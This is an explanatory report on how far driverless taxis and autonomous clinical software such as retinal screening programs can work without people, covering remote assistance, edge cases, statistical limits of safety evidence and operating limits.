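# Limits of autonomous AI in healthcare and self-driving cars, and human intervention in rare cases

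## What "autonomous" means for a car and for a clinical system

Engineers and regulators call a system autonomous when it completes a whole task without a person approving each step. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in fifteen American metropolitan areas, and a handful of medical programs produce a result from a photograph or an X-ray before any doctor has looked at the image. Both still need people. Taxi companies employ staff who respond when a car stops at a confusing arrangement of traffic cones, and a clinic that screens eyes with software still needs an eye specialist for patients whose photographs the software cannot grade. The two fields use the word "autonomous" somewhat differently, and the terminology for cars is more systematic.

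### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels of driving automation, 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. The relevant differences begin at Level 2 and concern how much of the job a person still does.

At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, but a driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers use in their own cars, is Level 2. At Level 3 the software does all of the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals that it cannot continue. At Level 4 nobody has to take over. If the software cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state such as parked at the kerb. The hardware and software that does the whole driving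 task in this way, with nobody in the driver's seat, is called an automated driving system. It still has operating limits (the standard's term is "operational design domain"), such as a mapped area, certain kinds of road or certain weather. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits and could go wherever a competent human driver could, but no taxi service uses one.

The limits on a car's autonomy matter as much as its level of automation. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, runs cars with no one in the driver's seat on city streets. It has kept these cars off freeways since a California restriction in November 2026. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo tests on freeways only with trained specialists behind the wheel.

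At Level 4, the software drives and brings the car to a safe stop, but it can still send questions to a remote worker. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) gives an example in which cones narrow two lanes to one, but some are out of line and others have fallen over. The software has low confidence about which lane is open, so the car slows or stops somewhere safe and sends its sensor data to a remote worker, who replies that the left lane is open. The software then checks the reply against its own sensor readings. If the lane looks clear and the advice falls within its safety rules, the car goes. If the reply and the readings don't match, the software can ask again, or reject the advice and keep the car where it is.

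This is called remote assistance. Off-site staff answer questions or suggest a path, while the vehicle's software keeps driving. In remote driving, an off-site person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly, and is its driver for as long as that lasts. According to Miller, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox works much as Waymo does, while the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote staff who can drive the vehicles. Tesla's staff in Austin monitored the fleet and stepped in when a car got stuck. It is unclear how much control they had, though Tesla advertised jobs that involved taking control of vehicles remotely.

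### A matching ladder in medicine

Medicine has no standard scale like the SAE scale that carmakers use. Regulators approve each product for stated indications for use, which limit it to, for example, a particular disease, type of patient, and camera. Products can still be ranked by what happens between the software's output and the patient.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the software advises a clinician. For example, it marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides what the spot means. At the next level, the software sorts or prioritises cases. Viz.ai's stroke program analyses brain scans and alerts a specialist when a large blood vessel looks blocked. A radiologist still reads every scan, but the software changes the order, so a patient it wrongly ranks low may wait longer than before.

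Autonomous clinical AI is software whose output becomes a diagnosis, report or prescription without a clinician approving that case first. The oldest American example is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. An assistant at an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's retinas. If the photographs are good enough to grade, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in twelve months. No ophthalmologist reviews the photographs before the patient gets the result.

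The two scales of autonomy do not match exactly. A Level 4 car does all of the driving inside its area, whatever happens there, whereas LumineticsCore answers one question about one disease. A car at speed must also act within the next second, even if only to stop safely, while a program that grades retinas can return no result with no effect on the patient except a delay. Outside emergencies, a request for help (the system's own signal that a person needs to answer a question or take over a case) therefore carries less risk in a clinic than on a road.

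### Four jobs that stay with people

"Human oversight" covers several very different jobs. A person may supervise continuously, watching the system and ready to step in at any moment. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes this stage for the company's newest vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which by July had begun driving itself with a specialist on board. In a new city, Waymo follows this stage with employee-only rides, with no specialist behind the wheel, and then opens rides to the public.

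A person may also answer when asked, as when a remote worker tells the car that the left lane is open. This can be much cheaper than employing a driver because the worker does not watch any one car for its whole trip.

A person may also review the system's decisions afterwards. For example, a radiologist might re-read a sample of the chest X-rays that a program reported as normal each month. In medicine, such a review can sometimes still help the patient if the clinic calls them back in time. Reviewing a car's mistake can't help the passenger who was in the car, but it may help later passengers.

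A self-driving car may also need someone to rescue it on site, because remote advice can't lift it out of water. Waymo's cars got stuck on flooded roads in San Antonio, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Of these people, only the supervisor has a chance to stop an error as it happens if the software has not detected it. The remote worker learns of a problem only if the car requests help, and the reviewer and the rescuer act only after the error. A company that removes the supervisor from the car is relying on the software either to handle every situation or to detect when it cannot.

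Drivers also do jobs other than steering, and these must be done some other way when there is no driver. When a lorry breaks down on an American highway, its driver sets out warning triangles. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that federal regulators recently let operators of Level 4 lorries use warning beacons on the cab instead. Passengers also need looking after. Waymo now takes unaccompanied riders from the age of 13 in some cities, and Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) describes a support team that contacts a teenager in difficulty, can bring a parent into the call and, if necessary, orders another car.

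### Who runs what in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States by a clear margin, and the best current count of its cities is 15. Published counts differ mainly because it kept opening new ones. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave 11 in April (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*), and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) raised the figure to 14 in September. Las Vegas makes 15, although Waymo was still admitting riders there gradually in late October. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) gave 15 in early November, as did Infobae on 3 December. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 in mid-November, which is probably an older count or a narrower one. Some lists also count San José separately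 from San Francisco. The service areas are very unequal in size. Waymo covers about 350 square miles of Phoenix, but in October it covered only 24 of Las Vegas.

The weekly number of trips is less certain. Pichai said in April that Waymo had passed 500,000 driverless rides a week, and Infobae still reported "more than 500,000" in December, compared with about 50,000 in May 2024. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimates a much higher total of over 900,000 a week by taking 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and scaling up by fleet size. That Bay Area figure looks wrong. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 rides for all of California in September, the busiest month so far, or about 357,000 a week. A Bay Area total of 1.4 million would leave almost no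 rides for the 900 or more cars in Los Angeles. If the 1.4 million is for the whole state, Herger's method gives roughly 2.5 million rides a month, or a little under 600,000 a week, which is consistent with Alphabet's figure.

Waymo had at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, according to Herger, who cites Bloomberg, and roughly 4,000 by October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Stumpf also cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo reports more than 270 million rider-only miles through June 2026, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle. It claims far fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had.

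It is harder to tell how autonomous Tesla's service is. It started in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed them there in January 2026. UA.News lists later, limited services in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami and Orlando, and adds that people drive Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because the company lacks the Californian permits for driverless passenger service. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel, was running in Austin and Dallas at the start of December, with Miami to follow on the 10th. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles with a supervisor, so the figure cannot be reliably compared with Waymo's. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest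 day ever* (2026) found 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars on the Texas vehicle register in November, but some registered cars may not be in use.

Zoox, whose vehicle also has no steering wheel, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the operator closest to Waymo in size. Baidu claimed about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a figure now more than a year old. In freight, Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Land Line reports that Aurora aims to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

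Few clinical systems work autonomously. The FDA lists more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, and nearly all of them advise clinicians or sort cases. Besides LumineticsCore, two other programs for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, are allowed to give a result without a specialist reading the images. In Europe, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is allowed to issue reports on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, while radiologists read the rest. The British program DERM is allowed to rule out skin cancer in some patients without a dermatologist. Utah is testing software that renews certain prescriptions. Most of these systems handle only the common, easy cases within one narrow task.

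### The rare situation and the person who answers

An edge case is a situation rare enough that the system's training and testing covered it poorly or not at all. It might be an ambulance with an unfamiliar pattern of lights, or a patient with two diseases that obscure each other's signs in the same medical image.

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a deployed system encounters. A fleet of self-driving cars may never encounter the same strange roadworks twice, but on most days at least one car will encounter something strange.

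People already disagree publicly about whether the person who handles rare cases is a temporary support, a permanent part of the system, or a sign that the system is not autonomous. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey objected on safety and national security grounds. Miller describes a hostile reading in which Waymo had admitted that its cars do not really drive themselves.

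Miller rejects that reading, noting that taxi drivers radio their dispatcher and truckers talk to their fleet manager about the weather, and nobody thinks them incompetent for it. But a taxi driver who gets no reply can usually still find a way around the cones, while a robotaxi may have to stay where it stopped, even if that spot is unsafe. Miller also argues that every edge case a car gets through becomes training data and prevents a later request for help, which would make the staff temporary. Yet he says the range of driving situations is practically infinite, which would make them permanent. Both can be true if new kinds of problems appear about as fast as engineers solve the old ones.

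California's figures fit that picture, though weakly. Hubbard counts 161,824 times that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, although the cars drove 18% more miles. A fleet that needed less help over time should show a falling rate. But freeway service resumed partway through the quarter and changed the mix of roads, two quarters make a short series, and some of the stops were surely for ordinary nuisances.

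Medicine has no such count, partly because the dependence is harder to see. LumineticsCore would be of little use without an ophthalmologist to receive the patients it refers, but nobody lists that doctor as a component of the product. The doctor does not work for the company that makes it and would be treating eyes anyway.

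## Estimating how much risk rare situations carry

A company that asks to withdraw its supervisors usually cites an average, such as the share of retinal photographs its software grades correctly or the number of crashes its cars have per million miles. Rare cases barely affect an average. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) write a system's overall accuracy as a weighted average of its accuracy on situations its data covered well and its accuracy on situations its data covered thinly, with each weighted by its share of all cases. Suppose 1% of a program's cases are unusual, and it gets 99% of the ordinary ones right. If it gets half of the unusual cases right, its overall accuracy is 98.5%. If it gets all of them wrong, its accuracy is still 98.0%, and a trial with a few hundred patients could not reliably detect the difference.

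An average can also combine conditions where a system does well with conditions where it does badly. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars. Cars with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven cars in most of the similar scenarios, but more likely to crash in some.

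Percentages are also hard to interpret without a unit. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on edge cases, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the standard were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. If that figure is the share of miles driven without an error, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would still make about 120 errors a week.

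### One driver's lifetime and a fleet's week

If an event happens once in 10 million miles of driving, most drivers will never encounter it. Waymo (2026) counts 170 million miles as 200 human lifetimes of driving, or 850,000 miles per lifetime. A driver would therefore encounter the event an average of 0.085 times in a lifetime, and the chance of encountering it at least once is 1 − e^(−0.085), or about 8%. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in March 2026, would encounter it every two and a half weeks on average.

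The event is equally likely per mile in both cases, so a passenger is no worse off riding with a large fleet. But a large fleet's operator can expect the event about 20 times a year, and because every car runs the same software, if it handles the event badly once, it will probably do so again. Testing before launch is unlikely to reveal the problem, since a million test miles would have only about a 10% chance of including the event.

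Averages over time can also mislead, because rare events often affect many cars at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives blizzards, wildfires, clock changes and Halloween costumes as examples. A fleet might go a year without encountering one of these and then have forty cars encounter it in one evening.

### Ten kinds of surprise or a thousand

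How much a repair helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are, and that number can't be inferred from the rate of surprises. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, based his best-known argument on this point.

Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. If the surprises come from 10 equally common kinds, each kind occurs once every million miles. Fixing how the cars handle one kind removes 10% of the surprises, so halving the rate takes 5 fixes. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, each occurs once every 100 million miles, and one fix removes only 0.1% of the surprises, so halving the rate takes 500.

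They also have to find each kind of surprise before they can repair it. The fleet meets about ten surprises in its first million miles. If there are 10 kinds, those ten surprises would typically include six or seven of them, and repairing those would increase the gap between surprises from 100,000 miles to nearly 290,000. If there are 1,000 kinds, the ten surprises would almost certainly all be different, and repairing every one would increase the gap to only 101,000 miles.

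Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used larger figures, with one surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the testers meet each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they meet only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman called a distribution with so many rare kinds "heavy-tailed". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone, and that a car would also need some way to detect that it has met a surprise.

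Nobody has shown how heavy the tail of rare situations in real driving is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his 2018 slides. He is more confident in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he calls the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. His main reason is that ordinary things combine in ways that change what a car should do. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. The training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this arrangement of them.

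The arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of rare situation. Training on toppled cones might also help a car handle toppled barrels, so a thousand kinds on an engineer's list might need only fifty repairs. The kinds are also unlikely to be equally rare. If a few are fairly common and the rest are very rare, early repairs will bring much more progress than later ones, so a company can't safely assume that its early rate of improvement will continue. The arithmetic also assumes that repairs keep working, and they don't always.

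### What a clean record proves

For the worst outcomes, such as deaths, a new system may have no events to count. A record with no such events still sets an upper limit on their rate, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Suppose that every trial (a mile driven, or a patient examined) carries the same chance p of the event, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

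(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a program has examined 300 patients without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.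 Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than the human one.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Fleets are now much larger. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles takes 16 months and 8.8 billion takes more than 40 years. A company can now cover the shorter distance in commercial service, but not before it starts carrying passengers.

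Even 275 million clean miles would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that software updates and changes to the roads may invalidate earlier miles, and that the rate for human drivers varies a lot with circumstances. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, estimated that New York's taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles. Showing that a fleet matches those taxis would take about 400 million clean miles. The miles are also not independent trials, because every car has the same defects and a storm affects many cars at once. Nor does the formula account for the conditions in which the miles were driven, so a clean record in dry weather gives no useful upper bound on the crash rate in snow.

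### Estimating the chance of something new

A log of past surprises contains more information than their rate. If the same few kinds keep recurring, the engineers have probably seen most of what there is. If nearly every surprise is new, they have not. Ordinary counting can't express this, since it gives a chance of zero to anything that has not yet happened. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the chance that ordinary counting leaves out the "missing probability mass". I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate is

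chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If a robotaxi company logs 200 requests for help and sorts them into 40 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This works because each of those 12 requests would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The remaining 188 requests would not have been new, since their kinds occur more than once in the log.

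The estimate can distinguish the two fleets in Koopman's argument, even though both meet surprises at the same rate. After ten surprises, the fleet facing 10 kinds would typically have seen about four of them exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40%. The true chance is about 35%. The fleet facing 1,000 kinds would probably have seen ten kinds once each, which gives an estimate of 100%, which is nearly right. With so few observations, though, luck could change either estimate substantially.

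The result also depends on how finely the cases are divided into kinds. "Roadworks", for example, might be one kind or fifty. Pal and colleagues show the effect with data from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities such as walking. When they subdivided the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 states, and a larger share of the data fell into states with little data. They also analysed 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 95% of the probability lay in groups with fewer than five admissions each. But a group needs almost 2% of the admissions to reach five, so the figure is high partly because the sample is tiny. It would be a mistake to apply it to clinical software trained on hundreds of thousands of patients.

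Developers who check the estimate after every test and stop testing the first time it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen threshold. The stake grows a little after each test that produces nothing new and shrinks by more after a test that produces a new kind of failure. Once the stake has grown twentyfold, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold.

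Li and colleagues tested this method on records of AI agents writing software, in which a second AI model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A 10% threshold would be useless for a car, and lower thresholds take more tests. The guarantee also holds only if the test cases resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A company entering a new city, or a hospital installing software developed elsewhere, often does not know how its cases will differ from the test cases.

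### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Rarity makes a system harder to train as well as to test, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity" (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, *Nature Communications*, 2024). Developers train a neural network in small steps. At each step they take a batch of examples, compute for each one how changing the network's settings would affect performance, and average the results to decide which way to adjust the settings. Most driving examples are uneventful, so they add random noise to the average but almost no information about safety.

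In a preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) show that if one example in a million is critical to safety, an average over all examples has at least a million times the variance of an average over only the critical ones. Averaging over all examples would therefore take about a million times as much data to reach the same precision. Their proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones, which they consider most plausible early in training, so the figure may overstate the problem for a network that already drives well. The published article stated that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available, although Waymo was by then providing about 50,000 driverless rides a week. The rarity of critical examples had evidently not prevented a commercial service within limited areas.

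Liu and Feng propose training the network only on critical events, which someone has to pick out. They say the training data should include near misses, in which the car did something right, as well as crashes, but should leave out the uneventful minutes before a crash.

Simulation can produce many rare, dangerous events. Liu and other researchers at the University of Michigan (2023) trained virtual cars to create dangerous encounters far more often than real traffic does, and found that this could make testing thousands of times faster. Testers can still estimate the real-world crash rate if they correct for the increased frequency of these encounters. For example, if simulated drivers cut in a thousand times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

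Waymo (2026), in *The Waymo World Model*, describes software that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars may never have encountered, including a tornado, a fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Such scenes can expose failures without endangering anyone, but they can't establish how often those situations occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a car comes too close to a collision "under standard traffic conditions", so the estimate depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic. Liu and Feng warn that the match is worst for dangerous behaviour, because there is so little real data to copy.

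Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Generative models weaken this objection somewhat because they can produce details that nobody specified. But they still learn from recorded data, and an engineer still has to recognise that the car's response to the floating furniture was wrong.

### Rare diseases and unusual patients

In medicine, the rare situation may be the disease itself. Suppose a program detects a disease in 95% of the people who have it and correctly clears 95% of the people who do not. A specialist clinic uses it on 100,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The program raises 9,500 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, so about two alarms in three are right. A health service then uses the same program to screen 100,000 members of the public, of whom 1 in 1,000 has the disease. The program raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false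 ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right, and clinicians must examine 5,090 people to find the 95 who have the disease.

The share of sick people a program misses is a better measure of its all-clears than the share of all-clears that are correct. In the same screening, the program clears 94,910 people, and only 5 of them have the disease. Such results are one attraction of letting software issue normal results by itself while people handle the rest. But a program that cleared everybody without looking would also be right 99.9% of the time.

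The share of cases a program misses is difficult to measure for a rare disease. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a test set of 100,000 scans contains about ten cases. A program that found all ten could still miss a quarter of patients with the disease. (The exact 95% upper limit is 26%. The rule of three gives 30%, but it is only approximate with so few cases.) The other 99,990 scans don't help measure the miss rate, because they come from people without the disease.

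Common illnesses can also form rare combinations. If 20 conditions each affected 5% of patients independently, any particular three would occur together in 1 patient in 8,000, so a training set of 8,000 patients would include each trio about once. Yet about 7.5% of patients would have three or more of the conditions, because there are 1,140 possible trios. Real illnesses tend to cluster, which makes some trios more common than this and others rarer.

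A type of patient may also be common in the population but rare in the training data. Say a program for skin lesions is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, and only 2% of its test photographs show dark skin. Its measured accuracy is 94.7%. In a clinic where 30% of patients have dark skin, its accuracy falls to 90.5%, and the extra errors are concentrated among those patients. The developer could have detected the gap before release by reporting accuracy for each group separately, provided the test set had enough photographs of each.

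### Rare and harmless, common and harmful

The risk from a situation depends on how often it occurs, how often the system handles it wrongly and how much harm an error does, so rarity alone does not make a situation dangerous. The invented figures below are for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

| Situation | Encounters a year | Share handled wrongly | Errors a year | Likely result of an error |
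|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an inflatable costume | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 | Needless stop |
| Driver on the wrong side of the road at night | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | High-speed crash |
| School bus stopped with its sign out | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Car passes while children may be crossing |

The costume and the school bus each lead to 10 errors a year, but stopping needlessly for the costume is much less serious than driving past a school bus when children may be crossing. The software handles school buses correctly 99.99% of the time, but because they are common, it still makes dangerous errors with them more often than with wrong-way drivers.

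Experience on the road supports the distinction. Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps, including Waymo's trouble with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases. Older records from California also include many routine crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers test cars from September 2014 to March 2017, found that the most common collision was a conventional car rear-ending an automated one. In 60% of cases, the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 miles an hour.

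Koopman would still call the school buses an edge case. His more recent essay defines an edge case as something missing from the training data, however common it is on the street, and adds that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. This definition is useful to engineers, who can't assume that software will recognize an object because people find it familiar. But if every software error is an edge case by definition, finding that edge cases cause the errors is no evidence that rare situations are the main danger.

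He also argues that risk matters more than frequency, and that a near miss is still a safety problem. A fleet that passed ten stopped school buses without hitting anyone could still report no injuries for the year, and under the rule of three, all of those miles would count in its favour.

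## Setting the conditions in which the system may work alone

A company can keep its software away from many rare situations instead of training it to handle them. For example, it can bar a robotaxi from driving in snow or restrict a retinal screening program to adults. The company writes these exclusions into the system's operating limits. Some limits are easy to enforce, but others depend on the software or a person nearby detecting that conditions have changed.

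### Roads, weather and speed

The easiest limits to enforce on a car are those its operator can draw on a map. The map shows where the service area ends and which roads inside it the cars may use, and it can also record each road's speed limit. If the route planner works only with permitted roads, it won't choose a forbidden one, even when the car's sensors have a poor view. Engineers can check this before a trip begins.

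Weather is harder to exclude because it can change during a trip. An operator can follow forecasts and official alerts for a whole city and suspend service in all or part of it when a storm approaches. The car can also detect some conditions itself, such as water across a lane, and slow down, turn onto another road or stop. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its flood planning, according to Claims Journal (2026), and its cars have software for detecting floodwater.

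### Patients, cameras and photographs

In medicine, the limits apply to the patient and the equipment. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people who had ever had retinal surgery or laser treatment, and people with certain other eye conditions, such as a blocked retinal vein. Every clinic used the same model of camera.

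The software can check only some of these limits. It receives four photographs, two of each eye, and an image-quality algorithm rejects them if they are badly focused or exposed or show the wrong part of the retina. The clinic's assistant can try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. But the photographs don't show whether the patient has been seeing floaters or whether another doctor has already diagnosed retinopathy. Someone at the clinic has to ask, because the software can't detect from its input that such a patient is outside its limits.

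A new camera also changes the limits. When Digital Diagnostics, the maker of LumineticsCore, paired an improved version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the handheld camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Because of these differences, the system's accuracy with the old camera would have been weak evidence of its accuracy with the new one.

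Regulators can also limit what the software may do, as in Utah, where the prescription software may renew only the drugs on a list.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider pictures of the same patients' retinas. Readers at a specialist centre graded these wider pictures without seeing the software's results, and completed the grading for 852 people.

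| Software's result | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Photographs not good enough | 10 | 23 |

The trial reported that the software referred 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). These figures differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. The specificity also includes a correction for the trial's recruitment of extra high-risk patients partway through.

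The software could not grade the photographs of 33 people (3.9%), 10 of whom had the disease. If the clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease reach one, or 88%. If it does not follow up on ungradable photographs, only 173 do, or 83%.

The software cleared 581 people, about two-thirds of the total, without a specialist's involvement. The readers found disease in 25 of them, but most of these cases were not urgent. The readers' photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the software referred 37 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form. When the readers also used a type of retinal scan that can reveal swelling, they counted 51 people with sight-threatening disease, of whom the software had referred 47.

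The trial is good evidence for a narrow claim. The comparison was demanding, and the software was tested in the kind of clinic, and with the kind of staff, that would use it. The trial also showed why laboratory results aren't enough, since an almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. But the result is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and although the paper compares the result with a target of 85%, the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The software's maker funded the trial, though an outside contractor locked the software and withheld the results from the company until the end.

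Human examiners also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found, on average, 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases, judged by the same grading standard. A clinic that replaces such an examination with the software may therefore miss fewer cases of diabetic retinopathy, but it may miss more cases of other diseases. The readers noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people whom the software graded, and the software did not refer six of those 11. Glaucoma is outside the software's indications, so this was not an error, but a patient who hears that the eye test was clear may not know that it didn't check for glaucoma.

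*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises several later studies, which cover more patients and some practical outcomes. In 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English national programme, EyeArt detected 95.7% of the disease that needed referral. In a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. Many patients that young would be below LumineticsCore's original minimum age of 22, so a clinic could not assume that the 2018 accuracy figures apply to them.

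Another randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, found that specialist clinics became more productive with the AI. Completed examinations and more productive clinics are benefits, but neither establishes that fewer people lose their sight.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, repeats the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The review says the software selects patients for referral and does not make a final diagnosis, whereas the productivity trial says the software alone makes the diagnosis. A specialist can correct a needless referral, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may wait a year for the next test. The review calls it exceptional that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract.

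### Normal chest X-rays

Some software, such as ChestLink, reports chest X-rays on its own only when it classifies them as normal. The main limit on this software is the confidence threshold for that classification, which the developer or hospital chooses. With a stricter threshold, the software reports fewer abnormal images as normal but leaves more normal ones for the radiologist to read.

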